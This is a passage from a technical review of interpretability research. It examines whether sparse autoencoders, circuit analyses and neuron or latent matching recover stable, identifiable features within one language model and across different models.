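Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in another to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a layer of Pythia 160M, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared, compared with 30%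 of 131,072 in Llama 3 8B.

Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains a single autoencoder will therefore miss features that would have appeared with another seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

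The features a method finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments by Leask and colleagues from 2025. In one, adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduced the smaller one's reconstruction error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. In the other, they trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions by describing each as a sum of about four others. Many latents may therefore be compounds of simpler ones, although this experiment tested only the dictionary, not what the network does with the directions.

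The training objective can produce such compounds by itself. Shi and colleagues report a derivation by Chanin and colleagues, which the following example applies to French. Suppose a network has one direction for French text and a perpendicular one for recipes, and every recipe in the data is in French. A dictionary with those two directions describes a French recipe with two active latents, each of strength 1, and has a sparsity penalty of 2. A dictionary with one latent for French text that is not a recipe and another for French recipes needs only one active latent, of strength 1.41, and has a penalty of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the objective favors the second. Its "French" latent is inactive on all French recipes. A researcher who looked only at the passages where that latent is most active would not notice this effect, which is called absorption.

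Some autoencoders depend less on their seed. Leask and colleagues also compared two GPT-2 dictionaries with 3,072 latents each and found a close match in the second for 94% of the latents in the first. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries and in those trained with the penalty on total activity described at the start. Their low figures come from TopK autoencoders, a newer type that has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input.

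### Plausible features in untrained networks

If a latent is active on a coherent set of texts, the network has not necessarily learned the corresponding concept. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and automated methods still found plausible descriptions for the latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirmed that latents from a GPT-2 with random weights can get high interpretability scores.

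A random network's activations still depend on its input, so texts that share words or letters tend to produce similar activations. A latent can respond to this similarity, and its description may then be true of the text without reflecting any effect of training on the network.

Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which annotators looked at the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in the language model BERT. The annotators saw a pattern in 80% of cases for single neurons and 82% for random directions, but in only 14% for random sets of sentences. Because the sentences that most strongly activate a random direction usually have something in common, a good label is weak evidence that a direction is special.

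### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

The comparisons of seeds show how many latents recur but not how those latents differ from the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and each on a billion tokens of text. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them.

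This figure is much higher than the 30% and 42% above. The network and layer were different, the dictionaries were smaller, and only the decoder directions had to match. The figure is also an average, and individual latents varied widely. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

Stable and unstable latents differed in what they responded to. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or broader topics. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

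Stable latents also mattered more to the network's performance. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted latents from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Deleting the stable ones still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the prediction of the next token. But these results are averages over ordinary text, so a latent for a rare dialect would barely affect them, though it might be what an auditor is looking for.

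How much recurs depends on the type of autoencoder, as a selection of their results shows.

| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each latent | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

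The most stable type gave the least accurate reconstruction. But the last two rows have the same share of variance explained, and one has three times as many unstable latents as the other, so seed dependence is partly a property of the method.

Whether latents reappear across seeds also depends on the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on the GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable. Checking for reappearance across seeds can therefore reveal a problem that good descriptions do not.

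### One plane, several dictionaries

When a latent fails to reappear, its information may still be present in the new dictionary in a different form. The months of the year provide a simple example. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 arranges the months in a circle within a plane of its activation space. Suppose that the circle is perfect, with the months 30 degrees apart, and that an autoencoder has three latents for them and may use only one at a time. It does best if each latent points to the middle of a group of four neighbouring months. But the groups can start in any of four places, and two runs might divide the year like this:

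| Run | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | December to March | April to July | August to November |
| Second seed | February to May | June to September | October to January |

Both dictionaries explain 72% of the variance, so the training objective gives no reason to choose between them. Each direction in one is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the usual threshold the dictionaries have no latent in common. After the first run, a researcher might report that the network has a feature for winter, and after the second, that it has one for spring. Yet the three directions span the same plane in both runs. The data determine a subspace but not the directions that should describe it, which is called basis ambiguity.

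Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in real autoencoders has this cause. They compared the directions of the unstable latents across runs and found that the main directions of variation in one run closely approximated those in the others. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run worked almost as well on another. Unstable latents thus occupy a recognisable region of activation space, even though their individual directions change from run to run.

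They also built an artificial dataset with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had generic directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Basis ambiguity is therefore enough to produce the pattern seen in GPT-2.

But the region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. The effective dimension of the unstable latents, a measure of how many dimensions they really use, was 59 to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any direction's squared length on average, so some agreement between runs is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues say the experiments do not prove that basis ambiguity explains every unstable latent.

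### The amount of training data

Some instability may arise because training stopped too early. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same strict criterion as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched the reference rose steadily with the number of training tokens.

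| Training tokens | BatchTopK, a variant of TopK | ReLU with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference. An autoencoder can therefore describe a network's activations well even if almost none of its latents would survive further training. The dictionaries were still related at this stage, since the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on a partner in the reference for 67% of the BatchTopK latents. But partners can differ in meaning. In one ReLU pair with moderately similar directions, the latent from the small run responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

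These figures do not measure seed dependence, and they may be too favourable. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries. The order of latents is arbitrary, so this would be very unlikely unless both runs had started from the same weights. Runs from different seeds might share less.

More data also helps only up to a point. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, if the best possible dictionary is unique, an autoencoder trained on a random fraction of the data eventually finds the same features as one trained on all of it. The months example doesn't meet this condition, and no amount of text about months would change that. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable latents fell at first as training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off at about 8%.

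### Different explanations of one behaviour

The search for circuits has the same problem. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts studying the same network with the same software would agree on which components and connections produce a behaviour. The network was GPT-2 small, and the behaviour was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

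Mahale varied seven choices in how to find a circuit, including how to switch off a connection, how to score the result and how large a circuit to accept. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. For each circuit, a fixed program wrote a statement about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and how widely it was distributed. A company might file this kind of statement under the EU's AI Act.

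The statements differed in 73% of pairs of analyses. The two most common statements contradicted each other, with 41% of the analyses attributing the behaviour to a widely distributed circuit in the early layers and 28% to a small circuit in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. Changing the random seed, which here selected the test sentences, made almost no difference. The choice of scoring measure mattered most, but 59% of pairs that used the same measure still disagreed.

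Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, because analyses that selected circuits of very different sizes could hardly agree on how distributed the behaviour was. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement rate fell to 27%, below the 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information about the network, but not enough for two analysts to rely on agreeing. The study covers one small network and one task, so the rate could be quite different for other systems.

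### What evidence can identify

Joshi and colleagues analyse problems like these in terms of identifiability. The four ways of grouping the months form an equivalence class, and a quantity is identifiable if it has the same value throughout such a class. The plane is identifiable because it is the same in all four, but the direction for December to March is not identifiable.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their main example. Suppose a researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. This does not show that the layer affects refusal, because an earlier layer might represent something else, such as the mention of a weapon, that influences both the activations and the refusal. Intervening on the layer rules out this alternative, within the limits described earlier, but does not show what would have made the model refuse a particular request that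 it answered. They call these three questions associational, interventional and counterfactual, and each requires stronger evidence than the one before. They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret about half of them as stronger than the evidence supported.

Two features may differ even when researchers cannot tell them apart with the tests they have. For example, a researcher who tests a network only on French texts about cooking cannot distinguish a French feature from a cooking feature, but could with a more varied dataset.

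Joshi and colleagues stress that identifiability is about what one can recover from the evidence, "not about what entities exist". This weakens the strongest version of the tool-relative reading, which holds that methods create the features they report. A feature can exist before any method detects it, just as the magnetised filing was different before anyone brought a magnet near it. When a latent changes between runs, the network may still have a definite feature that the method has failed to find, and the rise in matches with more data suggests that this happens often. In the months example, however, the circle is perfectly symmetric, so no fact about the activations could make one grouping correct. A single failure to reappear does not show whether the method missed a definite feature or there was no uniquely correct one to find.

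### Six levels of claim

Whether the choice of tool matters also depends on what the researcher claims. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, which the table applies to French.

| Level | What the claim about network A would be |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | A's activations allow a better guess about whether a text is French than one could make without them |
| 2. Accessibility | A certain type of decoder, such as a weighted sum of units, can read this off within a stated error |
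| 3. Identification | The analysis has recovered A's own direction for French, up to order, sign and scale |
| 4. Functional substitution | A behaves as before when the analyst's reconstruction replaces its activations |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes A's behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | An account based on the feature correctly predicts A's internal states and behaviour under new interventions |

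Meeting a higher level does not always mean meeting the lower ones. The autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens came close to level 4, since the network's predictions changed little when it ran on their reconstructions. But at level 3 they agreed with the reference on very few latents.

The experiments with different seeds and data mainly challenge level 3. A researcher can establish levels 1 and 2 without a dictionary, by training a simple classifier on A's activations for French and English texts. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the activations contain the information, regardless of what any autoencoder finds. Level 5 can also hold for an unstable latent, because adding its direction to the activations may reliably change the output even if another dictionary does not contain it.

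### Features larger than a single latent

Defenders of the other readings can reply that many of the experimental results did not depend on the seed. About half of the latents in GPT-2 reappeared in nearly every run, and the rest seem to fall largely into regions that also recur. If an analysis finds the same thing whatever its starting point, the natural explanation is that the network contains it.

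A feature that recurs across runs may still be a product of the method. Shi and colleagues describe a type of autoencoder whose reported stability resulted from using the same starting point for every run. In the GPT-2 experiments, however, the procedure that found stable latents in the trained network found few in the network with random weights. The recurrence in the trained network must therefore come largely from that network's training.

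*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offers the most ambitious defence. It assumes that each activation is a sum of at most K features from a much larger set of M, and that every combination of K features occurs in enough different strengths. It then proves that these features are the only efficient way to describe the activations. Any exact dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K of them for some inputs. Similarly, a language with a single word for "tree beside a sidewalk" but no word for "tree" would have to describe a tree in a forest as "tree beside a sidewalk, without the sidewalk".

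According to a second theorem, small autoencoders should find the most common features and larger ones should add rarer ones, if the number of active latents is suitable. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. For principal components, a standard alternative, the share was usually zero and never above 15%.

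They also found cases where a broad latent, such as one for words beginning with "a", broke up in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in large ones. It no longer broke up when they allowed more active latents in the medium-sized dictionaries, so some of the dependence on dictionary size may come from too strict a limit on active latents.

This is good evidence that many latents are more than by-products of one training run. But the theorems do not cover the months example, because they require that a small set of feature directions never be redundant, and any three directions in a plane are. The 20 artificial features that autoencoders failed to recover also lie in a plane, so those failures do not conflict with the theory. A network might well have atomic features for some properties and only a shared subspace for others. The models tested were text-embedding models, where the vector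 is the final output, so these tests do not show whether a language model's later layers use such features.

When different dictionaries recover only the same subspace, the claim can be about that subspace. Whether "GPT-2 has a feature for winter" is true depends on which dictionary one trains, but "GPT-2 represents the months in this plane" is true for all of them. How specific the claim must be depends on its purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that detecting a property requires only that it remain linearly separable, that steering a model's behaviour may require only the right subspace, and that editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual direction. If so, it doesn't matter for detecting French that two dictionaries divide French text differently.

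*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* similarly argues that a unit has a single meaning only if it corresponds to one causally relevant variable in the network's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The first condition depends on the network, but the second depends partly on what someone wants to explain. An analyst studying how a model chooses its output language may need only one French feature, while one studying its grammar may need to split that feature into many. They would report different features of the same network, and both could be right.

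## Whether the same features are found in different networks

Two autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different latents, so when latents differ between two networks, the cause may be the networks or the analysis. Some researchers analyse each network separately and then look for matches. Others take a feature found in one network and test it in another, or train a single dictionary on several networks at once.

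### Matching neurons

The oldest studies compared neurons directly, without an autoencoder. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers from different seeds and paired each unit with the most strongly correlated unit in another network. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so some features recurred almost exactly and others seemed to belong to one network. Some groups of units also spanned the same subspace in different networks but used different directions within it, as unstable latents do. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight vision models with different architectures and tasks. It counted two neurons as a match if each was among the five neurons most correlated with the other, and typically found about 50 shared concepts.

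Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied a stricter test to five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seeds. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another model, and subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly rotating that model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged across the other models, was above 0.5. Only 4.2% of neurons in GPT-2 small and 1.2% in GPT-2 medium passed. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, such as being active in medical texts. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that deleting universal neurons significantly worsens a model's predictions, and that over 80% of them remain universal later in training.

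A low share of matching neurons is only weak evidence against shared features. If two networks both spread their French direction over hundreds of neurons, comparing individual neurons could miss it completely.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched neurons between families of language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They counted two neurons as a pair if each was the other's best match. The number of pairs grew roughly as xᵅ, where x is the number of neurons per model and α is between 0.5 and 0.7. The number of neurons rises about fiftyfold from the smallest models to the largest, so the number of matched neurons should rise 7- to 15-fold, and their share of all neurons should fall to between 14% and 31% of its value in the smallest models.

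Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition for neurons. The features that help prediction most each get their own neuron, which makes them easy to match, while less useful features share neurons in combinations that differ between networks. Larger models have room for more dedicated neurons, but they also represent many more features. Consistent with this, the matched neurons became more selective in larger models, and the others did not to the same extent. Two neurons can be each other's best match even if their correlation is low, so some pairs may be poor. But untrained networks had few pairs and showed no trend with size, so the matching procedure alone does not explain the result.

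### Matching latents

If autoencoders succeed in undoing superposition, latents should match across networks better than neurons do. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attempts, including a 2024 comparison of language models by Lan and colleagues, found partners for only a minority of latents.

Ognev and colleagues compared four language models of one to two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They trained a separate autoencoder on each model and paired every latent with the most correlated latent in another model's dictionary. Several latents could share a partner, so the results are an upper limit for one-to-one matching. The median correlation was 0.43, and 35% of latents had a correlation above 0.5. Between two autoencoders trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds, the median was 0.77. Part of the mismatch between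 models therefore comes from training the autoencoders, though they tested only one pair of seeds.

One can also compare sparse codes without pairing latents. Bangachev and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on various models and, for each model, computed how similar its inputs were to one another. These similarities usually agreed better across models when computed from latents than from the original activations, including between image and text models.

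They explain this partly by the effect of superposition described earlier. In their model, an input has the same attributes in every network, but the attributes' strengths and directions differ between networks, as does random noise. Suppose one text is a French recipe and another is French news, and each attribute has strength 1. If the directions for recipes and news have an inner product of 0.3 in network A and −0.2 in network B, and all other pairs are perpendicular, the inner product of the two texts' activations is 1.3 in A and 0.8 in B. The inner product of the texts' ideal sparse codes is 1 in both networks, because the only attribute the texts share is French.

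This is good evidence that different networks represent the same inputs as having attributes in common. It is weaker evidence that they share individual features, because rotating one network's codes would mix all its latents without changing its table.

### Carrying features from one model to another

If two networks represent French with different directions, a map fitted between their activations can predict one direction from the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested such predictions between smaller and larger models from the same family (Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B). They trained the maps to reproduce the other model's activations, which ordinary stitching does not do.

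A map that sends an activation h to hP + b sends a feature direction v to vP, because a direction is a difference between activations and the shift b cancels. To transfer a whole autoencoder from a smaller model to a larger one, one maps the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space, applies the smaller model's autoencoder, and maps the result back. Combining these maps with the encoder and decoder gives an ordinary autoencoder for the larger model.

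The transferred autoencoders were better than random ones but clearly worse than those trained on the larger model. One reason is that the smaller model has fewer dimensions, so its dictionary can cover only part of the larger model's activation space. Starting from the transferred autoencoders still reduced the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance in Pythia 160M by 30 to 50%. The stitched GPT-2 models also fell short of the larger model. When GPT-2 medium's upper layers received activations from GPT-2 small, the combination predicted text only about as well as GPT-2 small.

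Simple classifiers transferred better. Averaged over eight tasks, a classifier trained on Pythia 70M and applied to the mapped activations of Pythia 160M was about as accurate as one trained directly on Pythia 160M. Directions for answering in a particular language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to transfer better for more common languages.

Chen and colleagues also asked which kinds of features transfer best. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a latent structural if it was active on every version and semantic if it was active on only some. They then multiplied each latent's activity by how strongly its direction favours the token that actually came next, and correlated this product between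 the original and the transferred latent.

| Type of feature | Result of transfer between GPT-2 small and medium |
|---|---|
| Structural | Fairly consistent, with most features transferring reasonably well |
| Semantic | Mixed, with many transferring very well and many poorly |
| Functional, such as controlling how certain the model's prediction is | The three features examined kept their roles |

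Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use much of their extra space for more specific meanings, while their representation of sentence structure changes less. The labels in this test don't correspond exactly to grammar and meaning. For example, a French feature would probably count as structural, because a rewritten French sentence is still in French.

A fitted map gives every direction in the smaller model, even a random one, a counterpart in the larger model. Only tests of that counterpart can therefore provide evidence that the larger model has the feature. The tests here used favourable pairs, since the models in each pair came from the same family and used the same tokenizer.

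### One dictionary for several models

Joint training avoids matching by giving several networks the same list of latents from the start. Ognev and colleagues describe two earlier methods. A crosscoder is one sparse dictionary trained on several sets of activations, usually to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. A universal SAE, first developed for vision models, uses one randomly chosen model to encode each batch of data, and every model's decoder reconstructs its own activations from that code.

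Ognev and colleagues' SharedSAE method gives each of four language models its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one dictionary of 32,768 latents.

1. Align the text. One model may read "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9". The method extends each model's window until all four contain the same text, and records each model's activation at the end of its window.
2. Encode. Each model's encoder turns its activation into a list a of strengths for the shared latents.
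3. Select. The method divides each list by its length, adds the four lists, and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model makes the selection alone.
4. Decode. Each model's decoder reconstructs that model's activation from the model's own strengths and, after rescaling, from those of each of the other models.

The objective is the average error of the first kind of reconstruction plus that of the second, plus a small term that revives unused latents. The division in step 3 is necessary because the models' activations differ greatly in size. Without it, Gemma accounted for 93% of the vote.

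A shared latent has a separate direction in each model, given by the matching column of that model's decoder. If one of the latents were for French, it would have the same place in the list for all four models, but each model would represent it with its own direction. The selection in training also lets a researcher later analyse one model without running the other three.

When each model selected its own latents, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. All four models selected the same latent for an average of 59 of the 128 places, whereas chance would give about 3. The median correlation of a latent's activity between models was 0.79, compared with 0.43 for matched separate autoencoders.

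Descriptions of latents also matched across models. Ognev and colleagues labelled 90 latents separately for each of the four models, without seeing the other models' labels, and all four labels named the same concept for 88 of them. They chose the candidates partly for their high correlations, so this overstates the agreement for a typical latent. In a separate sample of 100 latents, automatic labels reached the required clarity in only 10.6% of cases, though the rate for separate autoencoders was no better, at 4 to 10%.

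Ognev and colleagues added new models to an existing dictionary by freezing it and training only an encoder and decoder for each one. When they left out each of the four original models in turn and added it back this way, the dictionary explained about 98% as much variance as that model's own autoencoder. The figure was 101% for Hunyuan-1.8B, which is from a different company. It was also 101% for a chat version of the Llama model, even though the dictionary came from base models.

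### How much of the agreement comes from joint training

SharedSAE's objective rewards agreement because the models select latents together and each model's code must help reconstruct the others' activations. High correlations are therefore partly a result of the method. Comparing them with correlations from other procedures gives an idea of how much the method contributes.

| What Ognev and colleagues compared | Median correlation |
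|---|---|
| Axes of the residual stream in different models, best match | 0.14 |
| Latents from separate autoencoders for different models, best match | 0.43 |
| Latents from separate autoencoders for one model, best match | 0.77 |
| SharedSAE latents, each model selecting alone | 0.79 |
| SharedSAE latents, all models selecting together | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.90 to 0.79 measures the effect of selecting latents together during the test. The effect was much larger for SPARC, an earlier joint method. Its median fell from 0.94 to zero when each model selected latents alone, although the models still agreed on a core of about 7,600 latents. A study that reports only correlations under joint selection can greatly exaggerate how much the models share.

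The results also depend on training each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations. In an earlier, smaller version of SharedSAE, removing the term for this from the objective reduced the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and the share of variance that one model's code explained in another from 60% to 4%. Even without that term, training encouraged correlation, because the models selected latents together.

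In another control, randomly swapping latents that are used about equally often reduced the correlation to about zero, so the figures are not due to chance. The median was 0.72 on Wikipedia text, which was not in the dictionary's training data, so the agreement does not depend on the original text collection.

The frozen dictionary is the best control because a new model cannot influence which latents the dictionary contains. However, the new model's encoder still learns to pick the latents that the original models select. The encoder works like a large set of classifiers, one per latent, and its success shows that the information can be recovered from a weighted sum of the new model's activations. One could attach a network with random weights to find out how much of this depends on what the new model has learned.

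*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses adapters to translate activations from different models into a common space, then trains one TopK autoencoder there without information about which model each activation came from. The autoencoder's objective has no term for agreement between models. On matching inputs, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents, even when one of them was OLMo, which was not used to train the autoencoder. One latent responded to nationality words in every model. This agreement depends on the adapters, which had already aligned the models' activations.

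Training one autoencoder jointly on two networks can also produce matching features that the networks' representations do not determine. For example, if both networks arrange the months in a circle, separate autoencoders could group the months differently, while a joint one would use the same grouping for both. A shared latent is therefore better evidence that the networks share a subspace than that they share a direction.

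The method is also poorly suited to finding features that only one network has. Ognev and colleagues examined the latents that seemed specific to one model and found that only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, clearly responded in one model alone. But a latent that improves reconstruction for one model out of four reduces the total error less than one that improves it for all four, so training favours shared latents. The dictionary may therefore fail to reconstruct some features unique to one model.

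### Number representations in small and large models

Most of this evidence on latents comes from small models. SharedSAE's models have at most about two billion parameters, and the largest model in Chen and colleagues' experiments has nine billion. In *Convergent Evolution*, a study of how language models represent numbers, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in models with up to 671 billion parameters.

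The first test was for patterns that repeat as the numbers increase. If the embeddings of 7, 17, 27 and so on have something in common, a Fourier transform along the number line shows a spike at period 10. Every model, including transformers, newer recurrent networks and simple word embeddings, had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text had them.

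Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding, and this time the results differed between models. Among networks of about 300 million parameters trained on the same text, accuracy was about 87% for a transformer and 80% for Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design. For an LSTM, an older recurrent design, accuracy was 10%, which is chance level, even though its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

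Even and odd numbers show how this can happen. Write each number as n = r + 2m, where r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and let its embedding be the single value r + Bm. The averages for odd and even numbers differ by 1 whatever B is, so the spike at period 2 always has the same size. If B is 0.001, all even numbers lie below 0.5 and all odd ones at 1 or above, so one threshold separates them. If B is 10, the values run 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21 and so on, and no threshold works. A spike shows that the group averages differ, but the spread within each group can still make the groups inseparable.

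The two properties also have different causes. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall, the transformer kept its spikes but its accuracy on last digits fell to chance. When they exchanged the numbers in one text with those in another, accuracy fell to about 36%. The spikes therefore depend only on how often each number appears, while a readable last digit depends on the words and other numbers nearby.

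Whether two networks "have the same number feature" therefore depends on which property the claim is about. Almost any system trained on ordinary text has the spikes. A narrower class has a linearly readable last digit, including large language models, where accuracy was nearly perfect. A single design choice can determine whether a network belongs to this class. The LSTM also learned readable digits once the researchers added residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

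Whether a feature recurs across networks with the same architecture can depend on the training task. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, with up to three digits per token. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the networks had to add them in blocks of three, and the last digit became readable with either of two optimisers. When every number fitted into one token, the task did not require this structure, and the representations varied with the optimiser and the seed. A researcher who found a number feature in one of these networks could therefore expect to find it in another only when the networks were trained on the longer numbers.

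## Whether the same geometry means the same computation

Some feature claims are only about what a network represents. Others are also about what the representation does, for example that the French direction in network A makes A continue a text in French. The second kind of claim carries over to a network B with the same geometry as A only if networks that share a geometry also compute in the same way.

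Comparing two networks' geometries can miss what they have in common, because networks that do the same thing may have different geometries. It can also suggest a likeness that isn't there, because networks with matching geometries may do different things. "Doing the same thing" can mean having the same function, which is giving the same output for every input, or having the same algorithm, which also requires reaching that output by the same steps.

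### Equal roles, unequal shares of the variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two properties of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. Each property had its own output, which was a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so both had the same role in that layer. The trained networks computed both perfectly on new inputs.

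*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the layer's activity and the hard one only about 5%.

One cause is that networks learn easy properties first. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another is that networks can compute a hard property in more ways. To compute whether exactly one of two digits is 1, a network can check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods have different intermediate results, which can spread the activity over several patterns. When the researchers trained networks on the hard property first and counted every pattern in the relevant digits, the gap disappeared.

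Difficulty, frequency and architecture all affect how strongly a network represents a property. Properties present in 10% of the inputs took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Among image classifiers, networks without residual connections represented colour most strongly, while those with residual connections represented shape most strongly, although colour was easier to learn for both.

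An analysis that selects for large variance can therefore miss something the network uses. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two largest principal components of the layer, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy property but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard property recovered only when they kept at least four components. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because their reconstruction error depends most on whatever varies most.

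A two-unit layer shows how unequal variance affects similarity scores. Let e and h be the easy and hard properties, each 0 or 1, and let the activation vector be (3e, h). The readout divides the first unit by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, so the network outputs both properties correctly, but e accounts for 90% of the variance. Over the four possible inputs, RSA with straight-line distances gives a score of 0.998 between this network and one that computes only e, with activations (3e, 0), and −0.44 between it and one that computes only h, with activations (0, h). If we change the first network's activations to (e, h) and adjust the readout, its outputs stay the same but both scores become 0.5.

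Real networks showed the same pattern. Networks trained on both the easy and the hard property looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained separately on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that some of the similarity researchers find between systems may come from easy properties that dominate every system's representations. They also consider a more optimistic explanation, that networks can learn and compute only a few solutions efficiently.

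A property that accounts for a small share of the variance can still have a large influence on behaviour. For each property, Lampinen and colleagues subtracted the typical activation when it was absent from the typical activation when it was present. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference could reverse the network's answer about that property for every test input without affecting its other answer. The hard property required a smaller change to the activations than the easy one.

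### One function with many geometries

These networks show what training tends to produce. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out what is possible, at least for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function. Such a network computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x

with the hidden activation h = W₁x. As in the earlier examples, any invertible change of coordinates Q leaves the output the same if W₂ absorbs the inverse. If the columns of X are the inputs, the table of inner products between their hidden activations changes from

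XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X.

Rotations and reflections satisfy QᵀQ = I, so they don't change the table, but other choices of Q can. The hidden layer can also carry information the task does not need, provided the second set of weights multiplies it by zero or cancels it out.

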